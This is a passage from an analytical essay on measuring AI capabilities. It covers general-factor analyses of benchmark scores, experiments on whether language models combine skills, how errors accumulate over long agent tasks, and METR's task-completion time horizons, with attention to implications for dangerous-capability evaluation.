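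Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. With a steeper slope, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The published index uses the same approach but rescales the results to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

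Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully capture a model's capabilities, but they chose one because it is simple. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score even if it is very capable in its own field. A model trained intensively for one kind of attack could therefore get an unremarkable score, which is a serious limitation for anyone concerned with dangerous abilities. Epoch also publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and hacking.

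Another objection concerns the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that the index can rank models but can't establish how far apart they are. The distances depend on the assumed curve. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. Other curves can fit the scores equally well but give different distances. The essay adds that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so the benchmarks change along with the models they measure.

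The objection has little effect on rankings. According to the essay, replacing each model's index with its rank gives much the same picture, and the two correlate at about 0.97. The objection matters more for safety thresholds, because a five-point rise in the index may make no difference to a model's chance of completing an attack at one starting level and a large difference at another. An evaluator would therefore have to test the attack itself to learn how the index relates to the chance of success.

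### Release date and model size

A strong general factor can appear even when no single ability produces it. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, later AI models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI cites a benchmark with results for models from 2019 to 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, so the benchmark will correlate strongly with any other that covers a similar span.

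Researchers can check how much of the general factor depends on release date by subtracting the trend over time from every benchmark's scores and repeating the analysis. When Zhu did so, the main factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the data are compatible with anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 percentage points. Krakauer, using five benchmarks and 19 models, found that the factor's share of the total variance fell from 90% to 77%, and that every correlation between benchmarks remained positive. So release date probably explains part of the general factor, but a substantial factor remains without it.

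The adjustment may remove too much. Zhu points out that newer models are built with better data and training methods, so part of the trend is real progress. If developers had found a way to raise one general ability a little every month, subtracting the trend would remove much of the effect the analysis was meant to find.

Release date can't be the main explanation in every sample. Of the models left after Ilić and Gignac first removed duplicates, half had joined the public leaderboard within a period of about 100 days. Size is a better candidate in that sample, because the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation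 between 19 reasoning and language tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities. Two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the common variance, replaced the single dominant one, which had 72%. This is weak evidence that size had created the dominant factor, because rescaling the scores with an S-shaped curve, without including size as a separate cause, produced almost the same split. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling had the opposite effect and raised the main factor's share to about 92%. These percentages therefore depend heavily on choices like rescaling, and not only on the AI systems being measured.

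Even where model size explains the general factor, the factor may still be real. A larger model might have a greater general ability to learn, or it might have room for more unrelated skills.

### Deep and contingent readings

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on every ability.

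Past AI systems have included both narrow and general ones. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. The Claudiness component is some evidence for the contingent reading, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence, and gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy this data if improvement in one area readily carried over to others. The spending isn't conclusive evidence either, because specialised training might also help in other areas.

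A better test would be to find an ability that no developer had trained for and see whether it improved along with the others. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure that any task is new to a model. Selection is also a problem, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract the most attention. The visual puzzle that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted is the kind of unusual task this test requires, but outsiders can't be sure that developers haven't trained for it either.

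Psychologists have debated a similar question about people. Krakauer distinguishes g, the general factor, as a statistical regularity, which almost everyone accepts, from g as a real capacity that causes the regularity. Under several theories, the regularity exists but no such capacity causes it.

Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, from 1916, is the simplest explanation of how test scores could correlate without a general ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share 36 abilities on average, and if all the abilities vary equally from person to person, scores will correlate at 36/60, or 0.6. All pairs of tests will tend to correlate positively, and a strong first component will appear, even though there is no general ability. Something similar could happen in AI models if each benchmark draws on a large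 sample of the facts and techniques in their training data. Most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, which could strengthen the effect by giving their models a similar mix of skills.

According to mutualism, abilities start out separate and help one another grow. For example, reading enlarges a child's vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. According to process overlap theory, different tests require some of the same general-purpose processes, such as keeping a goal in mind while ignoring distractions, along with processes specific to each kind of test.

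Mutualism is a third possibility besides Epoch's two worlds. Practice at programming might improve a model's step-by-step reasoning, which then improves its mathematics, without a single ability behind all three. Process overlap is more relevant to integration. Holding on to a goal and noticing errors are much of what a model needs to combine skills, so if many benchmarks depend on them, the general factor could partly be a measure of integration. However, short questions probably require little of either, and a correlation table can't show which of these mechanisms produced the correlations.

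These explanations have different practical consequences. In the deep world, a developer who makes a model better at office work also makes it better at planning a cyber attack, and leaving dangerous material out of the training data offers limited protection. In the contingent world, a dangerous skill comes mostly from training on that skill or a similar one. Removing the material would then help more, but a high general score would be a poor guide to unmeasured dangerous skills. Under mutualism, the risk would be somewhere in between, and some kinds of harmless training would add to it much more than others.

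### Correlation across models and the use of skills together

None of these explanations settles whether models can combine their skills, because factor analysis compares many models' scores on separate tests and doesn't measure how one model uses several skills together on a single task.

Suppose three models' scores on individual skills predict success rates of 20%, 40% and 80% on a complete attack, but their actual rates are 10%, 20% and 40%. Each model succeeds half as often as predicted when it has to use the skills together. The predicted and actual rates still correlate perfectly, so a factor analysis would treat the complete attack as one more measure of general ability, and a very good one. It would miss the integration gap because correlations ignore differences in level.

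Factor analysis also depends on differences between models. If no current model can keep a laboratory project on course for months, all models score zero on that ability, and it can't appear as a factor. Yet the lack of that ability could be what prevents serious harm, and the first model to gain the ability might be far more dangerous than its predecessors without scoring unusually well on any other test.

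A strong general factor is consistent with the argument that skills multiply. Under the product rule, a model has to be strong in every skill to complete the whole task reliably. If skills were independent, few models would be strong in all of them. A general factor makes such models more common, because models that are strong in one skill tend to be strong in the others. General ability could therefore rise steadily while success on complete operations rose much faster.

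### What a strong factor lets an evaluator predict

A general factor is useful in practice because it lets an evaluator estimate results that nobody has measured. Zhu tested this on four benchmarks that stand in for paid or agent work, such as professional assignments, customer service and tasks in a computer's command line. The plain average of a model's other 11 scores explained, on average, 77% of the variance in each benchmark. Using three factors instead of one average raised the figure to 81%. This modest gain appeared with simple linear methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees, so it is somewhat fragile.

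A prediction that accounts for 77% of the variance still has a typical error of nearly half a standard deviation. If success rates on a dangerous task had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the typical error would be between 9 and 10 points. A model predicted to score ten points below a safety threshold would actually be above it about one time in seven, if the errors follow a bell curve. Such predictions are accurate enough to help decide which models to test first, but hardly accurate enough to establish that a model is safe.

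The 11 scores in Zhu's test included those from the other benchmarks of paid and agent work. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried the harder problem of predicting agent results without using any agent tasks. From nearly 60,000 short test items on subjects such as logic, programming and following instructions, they chose 100 for each of four agent benchmarks, three about software and one about finding answers with tools such as a web browser. They predicted the results of each of 14 models using only the other 13 to choose the items and fit the equation.

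The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.81, and the method picked the better of two models 84% of the time. Short tests are therefore very informative about which agents will do well on whole tasks of this kind. If integration were a largely separate ability, short items should have predicted agent results badly, so this is some of the best evidence against that idea.

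For a benchmark in which agents fix real faults in software, 65 of the 100 items chosen came from tests of visual understanding, even though the task involves only text. Few tested programming or planning. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already do the programming items, so those items did little to tell the models apart. The method selects items that separate strong models from weak ones, whether or not the task requires the skills those items test.

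The prediction works without measuring the parts of the task, but it could fail when a model is unlike those used to set it up. For instance, intensive training on software repair might greatly improve an agent without changing its visual puzzle scores. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models with a new design or a different kind of training, which are also the models evaluators would most like to forecast.

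Errors in predicting a model's scores from its general level can reveal where it is unusually strong or weak. The single scale of Ho and colleagues predicted models' scores well on most benchmarks with plenty of data, but it underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 at fixing software and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a benchmark based on images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Evaluators could look for dangerous specialisation by flagging any model that does much better at hacking or biology than its general level implies.

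### Whether agent tasks stand apart

The Claudiness component suggests that skill at agent tasks is partly separate from general ability. If so, two models with the same index score could differ in how well they carry out a long operation, and an evaluator who relied on the index would miss the difference.

Newer evidence gives less support for a separate dimension. In Zhu's data from July 2026, the four benchmarks of paid and agent work correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, and they did not form their own factor under the rule Zhu set in advance. They did group together when Zhu extracted three factors, but parallel analysis supported only one factor. With 96 entries, the analysis could easily miss a small separate factor.

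The two analyses used different benchmarks and models, so both could be right. Claude's lead on agent tasks may have come from Anthropic's early investment in them, and the pattern could have faded once other developers caught up. That would fit the contingent reading, in which developers' priorities determine which abilities go together. Testing conditions may also explain some of the pattern. Ho and colleagues note that the results Epoch collects from outside sources generally don't use the same scaffold for every model, and a good scaffold could raise a model's agent scores without affecting its mathematics score.

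Even if an agent factor were well established, its cause would still be uncertain. The benchmarks behind the Claudiness component require a model to operate unfamiliar software, a skill that testers can measure separately, and to keep a long job on track, which is integration. Either ability could explain why a model does well on all of them. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to check that a model can do every part of a task before testing it on the whole task.

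## Whether models can combine skills they already have

A model's ability to combine skills is easiest to test within a single answer. A model might correctly name the director of *Jaws* and give Steven Spielberg's birth year, but fail when asked for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap as the share of examples in which a model gets both steps right but the combination wrong. Press and colleagues had found such a gap in GPT-3 models, and the 2025 paper found it in newer models too.

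Single-answer tests leave out much of what combining skills involves. The model seldom has to choose which skills to use, and it rarely gets a chance to detect a failed step and try something else. However, these tests let experimenters control which skills the model has.

### Why better prediction should bring more combinations

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Some loss is unavoidable, because a writer could continue most sentences in several ways. The rest, called excess loss, comes from the model's mistakes. Arora and Goyal (2023) argue in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that as excess loss falls, a model should improve at combinations of skills almost as fast as at single ones.

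Arora and Goyal give the example of a sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Working out who "they" are takes grammar, a sense of cause and effect, and some knowledge of councils and protests. A person has no doubt about the answer, so a model that assigns the two groups equal probability has excess loss there. Arora and Goyal assume that every piece of text needs several skills like these, drawn at random from a long list that nobody has to write down. They also rely on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier models. Under one such law, making both a model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss.

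Suppose a model makes comprehension errors on 10% of paragraphs, and each paragraph requires four skills. If the paragraphs are joined two by two, at most 20% of the double paragraphs contain an error, and each requires eight skills, or four random pairs. A model ten times larger makes errors on 5% of single paragraphs, so it makes errors on at most 10% of double ones. The theory therefore guarantees as much about the larger model's pairs of skills as about the smaller model's single skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four.

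Training text can't contain examples of every combination of skills. A list of 1,000 skills gives about 41 billion sets of four and 8 trillion sets of five. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) estimates that one large public collection of training text has at most 50 billion sentences. A model that could combine the skills in even a tenth of the sets of five would therefore be combining many sets it had never seen in training.

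Each double paragraph in the argument is two paragraphs placed side by side, and nothing in the second depends on the first. So the guarantee is weak evidence about tasks in which a model has to apply one skill to the output of another, as most steps of a cyber attack require.

### Skill-Mix

Yu and colleagues built a test on this idea. It works as follows:

1. The testers pick a number of skills, k, at random from a list of 101, such as metaphor or red herring, and an uncommon topic, such as sewing, from a list of 100.
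2. They give the model a definition and an example of each skill, and ask for a text on the topic that uses all of them in at most k − 1 sentences.
3. The model looks over its answer and may improve it.
4. A second model grades the text, with one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length.
5. The testers repeat this for 100 combinations, with three attempts at each, and count the best attempt.

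In one example, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using self-serving bias, metaphor, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism (an argument from what is usually true). Its duellist called victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground" and blamed any defeat on uneven ground. The answer had four sentences instead of three, but GPT-4 corrected this on a second look. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average over questions of this size.

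The table shows how often three models from 2023 earned full marks when graded by GPT-4. Yu and colleagues stopped testing a model once its score fell very low.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |

Yu and colleagues also ran a harsher version of the test, in which they dropped the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the answer mentioned by name. GPT-4's score fell to 12% for five skills and 8% for six. From the frequency of the skills and topics, they estimated that training text could contain at most 7% of the five-skill combinations. Even if GPT-4 had copied all of those, about two-fifths of its five-skill successes would have used combinations absent from the training text. The estimate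 assumes that skills occur independently of one another, which they checked only for pairs.

The grades are rough. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat gave itself full marks on 47% of three-skill combinations, while GPT-4 gave it full marks on 2%. Some of the rankings are hard to explain by a single general ability. Qwen-14B-Chat beat LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on standard tests of knowledge, programming and school mathematics, but it combined two skills 16% of the time, compared with 28% for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. Yu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained some models too heavily on material resembling the standard tests.

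### Learning to combine from examples

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, tried to teach small models to combine skills, as GPT-4 already could. They had GPT-4 write about 14,000 short texts, each using one, two or three skills, and trained two small models on them. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. In the main test, the models had to combine other skills, such as logic and common sense, which they had practised only one at a time.

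These are the shares of full marks on that test for one of the models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat:

| Extra training | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Texts with one skill | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Texts with one, two or three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

By the product rule, a model that had practiced single skills should have managed three together about 66% of the time, but it managed only 5%. Some of that shortfall comes from the length limit, since the model had one sentence for one skill but only two for three. The limit was the same for the last two rows, so it can't explain the difference between them. Adding combined texts to the practice raised the single-skill score by only 9 points but took the three-skill score from 5% to 37%. This is good evidence that combining skills has to be learned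 partly on its own, at least in small models. Practice on combined texts carried over well to unfamiliar skills but rather weakly to larger combinations.

Experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, mostly agree. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained one copy of a small model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another copy on sequences of them. Training on sequences also made the model good at single operations, but training on single operations helped little with sequences. On the hardest task, which splits into branches and later merges their results, both copies were almost perfect at the single operations, yet the copy trained only on those solved almost none of the longer problems.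 *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both.

Researchers disagree about whether a model needs to see any combined examples before reinforcement learning starts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine text-changing functions it already knew, including more of them at once than it had practised. Training the model to predict the next word of the same data did not have this effect. In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, a model that had first seen two-part arithmetic problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three, four and five parts. Reinforcement learning did not improve a model that had not seen such examples, even though it had all the separate skills.

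How easily models learn to combine skills depends on the structure of the combination as well as its size. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which a model must reach a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers. Models learned solutions that split the calculation into parts of similar size before they learned long, lopsided ones, and some lopsided ones stayed unreliable.

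Yuan and colleagues also report that training a model to combine skills in one kind of task helped it combine skills in another, where it knew only the separate skills. If this holds outside toy problems, training on harmless combinations could make a model better at dangerous ones without changing its score on any single dangerous skill.

### When examples of the parts make the whole worse

A model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any training. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models examples of two simple tasks, a few examples of the two combined, and then a new combined problem. In one case, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the words". With both symbols, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor".

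More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the simple tasks usually made the models worse at the combined problem. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of examples of each simple task from 2 to 30, Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5%. The models often did only one of the two operations. They seemed to match the new problem to whichever examples shared a symbol with it, so extra examples of the opposites task made them more likely to give opposites without doing the other operation.

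Writing out the intermediate steps in the combined examples did not reliably help, because the models could attach a skill to the wrong step. Rewriting each simple example as a combined one with a marked gap for the missing step did help. The models could evidently do more once the prompt made the structure plain, so their original failure was partly due to the prompting. Most of the 12 models were also old by 2025, and several dated from 2023.

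### One call or two

The most dramatic failure comes from *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), which tested open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and included a useful check. Each skill was a "soft prompt", a small block of numbers placed before the input. Training adjusts these numbers and leaves the model itself unchanged. One soft prompt has the model move the first of eight digits to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another has it swap the digits in each neighbouring pair, which turns that result into 66747328.

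In the one-call condition, the model received both blocks in the right order and had to return the final result at once. In the two-call condition, the testers had the model apply the first skill, then gave it the output as the input for the second. Average accuracy across the models and tasks was between 0.9% and 7.6% with one call, and between 88.2% and 100% with two. Weak individual skills can't explain the gap, because in a second set of tasks, which involved editing names and totals in records, accuracy was at least 90% on each skill alone, so the product rule predicts at least 81% for each pair.

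The researchers also paired the new digit skills with familiar operations that the models had learned earlier and had seen beside the new skills during training. Every model had a median accuracy of 100% in one call, in both orders, though one model had a fair number of weaker results. So the models could do two operations in one call, and the failure depended on which operations they were. The test changed both the operation paired with the new skill and how familiar that pairing was, so it can't show which mattered.

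Two models practised new skills beside particular partner blocks and reached median accuracies of 98% and 95%. When the researchers replaced the partners with separately trained blocks that did the same operations, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The models had apparently learned to use particular blocks together rather than the operations in general.

Few real systems store their skills this way. When the models were given written instructions instead of blocks, the largest model's one-call accuracy came within 10 points of its two-call accuracy on 17 of 29 record-editing pairs. Two calls also gave the models more computation and a written intermediate result. The study did not let the models reason step by step, so its one-call figures are a poor guide to how an agent that can reason in writing would perform.

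### Evidence from frontier models

A frontier agent can write down an intermediate result and read it back, which gives it much of what the second call provided. The limits on a single answer then apply only to the work it does between notes.

Those limits have loosened. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested whether models could combine facts without writing out any reasoning, for example by naming the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of questions that combined two facts and 3.9% of those that combined three. Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34%, although its setup made it harder to rule out hidden reasoning. With four facts, every model scored at or near chance. Newer models did not always do better, as Claude Opus 4 outscored its successor, Opus 4.5.

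Models combine facts much more reliably when the facts are in the prompt than when they have to recall them. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three large open models, with reasoning switched off. When the models had to recall two facts they knew, they combined them only 37% to 64% of the time. When the facts were in the prompt, they combined up to three at least 94% of the time, even among 16 decoy chains. An agent's notes also put facts in its prompt.

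Some gaps remain in newer models. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) took science questions that Claude Opus 5 had answered correctly in all three trials and put ten in one prompt. Accuracy fell by about 7 points. The selection method may explain part of the drop, because a question that a model gets right 80% of the time has a 51% chance of being answered correctly in all three trials. The questions were also unrelated, so the test measures how well a model handles many tasks at once more than how well it combines them.

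Larger drops often have mundane causes. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave three models up to twenty instructions for one answer, such as a word limit or a required heading. The share of instructions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed fell from 96% with one instruction to 60% with twenty, and GPT-5-mini's share fell to 20%. But the researchers chose the instructions at random, and some contradicted each other, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150.

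A result can even reverse depending on how the combined score is predicted. *CDR-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can follow recipes for cleaning data. In one area, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 75.9% on five subtasks and scored 50.6% on the combined task. That is well below its average, but about twice the 24% predicted by multiplying the five scores, which assumes that failures are independent. Its mistakes probably clustered in the same documents. In another area, GPT-5.5 scored 46% on the combined task, while the product of its three subtask scores is 35%.

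Models do sometimes clearly fail to combine skills they have. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) classified 33% to 48% of groups of related mathematics problems as failures of composition, depending on the model. Removing apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%. In one case, a model solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts, but failed all eight attempts at the whole problem after being given the answers to both steps and an outline of the solution.

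Most of these experiments told the model which skills or facts to use. *SkillNet* (2026) comes closer to an agent's situation. Its "skills" are ready-made packages that an agent can load, and it tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents did clearly worse when they had to find and combine packages from a large public library than when they received the right ones, especially on hard tasks. Poor packages in the library may explain some of the drop. Still, these agents seem to be worse at choosing the right skills than at combining two that someone has already chosen for them.

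## How errors accumulate over long tasks

Most of the experiments on combining skills combined two to five skills. A cyber attack or a large software project can take hundreds of steps, so even a small chance of error at each step can determine whether the whole task succeeds.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. If its mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the model succeeds with probability pⁿ.

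The same formula gives the longest chain the model can complete at a chosen overall success rate s. The chain must satisfy pⁿ ≥ s, and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) ≥ ln(s). Dividing by ln(p), which is negative, reverses the inequality, so n can be at most ln(s)/ln(p). With 98% success per step and an overall success rate of 50%, the limit is 0.693 ÷ 0.0202, or about 34.3, so the longest chain is 34 steps.

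| Reliability per step | Success on 32 steps | Longest chain at 50% success | Longest chain at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 6 steps | 2 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 13 steps | 4 steps |
| 98% | 52% | 34 steps | 11 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 68 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 692 steps | 223 steps |

When a model's score on a test of single steps rises from 95% to 99%, its success rate on the 32-step chain nearly quadruples. As in the earlier example of five improving skills, this jump requires no new ability.

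Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that slow progress on short tests can also hide fast progress on long tasks. A model that completes 8-step tasks half the time has to raise its per-step accuracy from 91.7% to 95.8% to complete 16-step tasks at the same rate. Going from 64 steps to 128 requires only an increase from 98.9% to 99.5%.

This makes it hard to predict success on a whole task from tests of its parts. If a model gets 98 out of 100 test questions right, its true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 99.8%. The formula then predicts a success rate on 32 steps of between 10% and 93%, a range too wide to be useful. Evaluators would need thousands of questions per skill to narrow it much.

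### Recovering from mistakes, and repeating them

The formula assumes that one mistake makes the whole task fail, but agents can often try again. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, notices some of its mistakes, and retries each of those once with the same 90% chance of success. If it notices half of its mistakes, each step ends up right 94.5% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9), and the chance of getting all 32 steps right rises from 3% to 16%. If it notices four-fifths, that chance rises to 40%. If it notices all of them, each step ends up right 99% of the time, and the chance rises to 72%.

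A model with mediocre steps and perfect checking gets the same whole-task score as a model that gets 99% of steps right and never checks. Only a test of the separate steps would show that the first model succeeds because of integration and the second because of its individual skills.

More retries can't make up for poor checking. A model that detects four-fifths of its mistakes completes the task only 49% of the time, even with unlimited retries, because the mistakes it misses still ruin the task. Retries also don't help when a mistake can't be undone, such as when an intruder sets off an alarm.

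Retrying also works less well if mistakes make further mistakes more likely. A failed attempt usually stays in the text that the model reads next, and may mislead it. Suppose seeing the failure lowers the retry's chance of success from 90% to 50%. Even with perfect checking, each step then ends up right only 95% of the time, and the chance of completing the 32-step chain falls from 72% to 19%.

When one mistake makes others more likely, the formula can also underestimate how often a model finishes a task without error. A model that gets 99% of steps right until its first mistake and 90% afterwards will complete 32 steps without a mistake 72% of the time, because the lower rate applies only after a mistake. But its average accuracy over all steps is about 97.7%, from which the formula predicts only 48%. The prediction is too low because the mistakes are concentrated in a minority of runs.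 Something similar probably happened in the data-cleaning test where Claude Opus 4.7 did twice as well as the product of its subtask scores predicted.

### An experiment on execution alone

Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They designed a task that requires only execution. The prompt contains a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and gives the new total. The model doesn't need its own knowledge or plan, because the dictionary and the sequence of words provide them.

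They first tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the share of runs without a mistake fell quickly, dropping below 50% within 15 turns even for the best model, Qwen3-32B. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would still have had 86% of its runs free of mistakes after 15 turns. Larger models went much longer without a mistake than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect at a single step. The models were also much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers, or only add them, than when they had to do both.

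Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy falls over a long run because the growing text confuses the model or because the model imitates its own earlier mistakes. They replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no mistakes in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that training teaches language models to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

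Increasing model size solved only one of the two problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect for 100 turns after a correct history, but they still did worse after a history that contained errors.

Self-conditioning can't explain the early collapse to below 50%, though, because a model can't imitate its own mistakes before it has made any. The first mistake must have another cause, such as the length of the text. Self-conditioning determines how much performance worsens afterwards, which matters most in tasks where the model could still recover.

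Reasoning models did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models toward correct answers instead of likely text. The models' written reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which prevents them from copying mistakes but also from finding and repairing them.

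Other remedies were less effective. Deleting old turns from the history helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their answers did not fully remove the effect. Taking the majority answer from several attempts lengthened the runs only slightly.

In a final experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and looked for the largest number of words whose values they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These scores are now out of date, but the gap between the last two is still instructive. By the formula, Claude 4 Sonnet made about one mistake in 2,000 steps and GPT-5 about one in 10,000. Both would look perfect on an ordinary test of looking up and adding numbers, yet GPT-5 could handle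 five times as many words.

The running total is a very artificial task with one correct sequence of actions, whereas a real agent chooses among many. Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including one set in a simulated online shop.

AI performance falls more with task length in some kinds of work than in others. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to over two hours. With partial credit for finished subtasks, the average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 for the shortest to 0.44 for the longest, while on document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A fault in one part of a program can break the rest, whereas long document tasks may consist of many similar pieces,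 where a mistake in one doesn't affect the others.

Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. The strongest models had the most meltdowns, in up to 19% of runs, which the researchers attribute to more ambitious strategies. But their detector flags a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses, so it may misclassify some resourceful behaviour as a meltdown, and it could miss an agent that keeps repeating one action.

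### Whether sustained execution is a skill

A skill is something that a short task can test, and short tasks don't reveal how well a model sustains execution. On the first turn of the running-total test, most of the models looked the same. There is still a case for treating sustained execution as a skill like any other, since the test is easy to run and measures one thing.

It makes more sense to divide the result in two. Skill covers the model's reliability on a single, fresh step and the success rate pⁿ this predicts over n steps, while integration covers any departure from that prediction. The departure may come from the model getting worse as the record grows, copying its mistakes or repairing them. By this measure, Qwen3-32B had a large integration gap, even though its task didn't require choosing or ordering anything. A model that fails a long task at exactly the rate its single steps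 predict has no integration gap and needs more reliable skills.

### METR's time horizon

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so METR measures their length by the time a skilled person needs. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon reflects how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents are often several times faster than people.

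The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from a few seconds to more than 20 hours of human work. METR paid professionals to do many of them and took a type of average of their successful times. For the others, it relied on estimates. Each agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

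success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

METR counts a task as long only if nobody could split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. The time horizon therefore comes closer than the running total to measuring how well a system integrates its skills, but it also rises whenever the separate skills improve.

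The horizon has grown very quickly:

| Model | Date of METR's result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about one working week |

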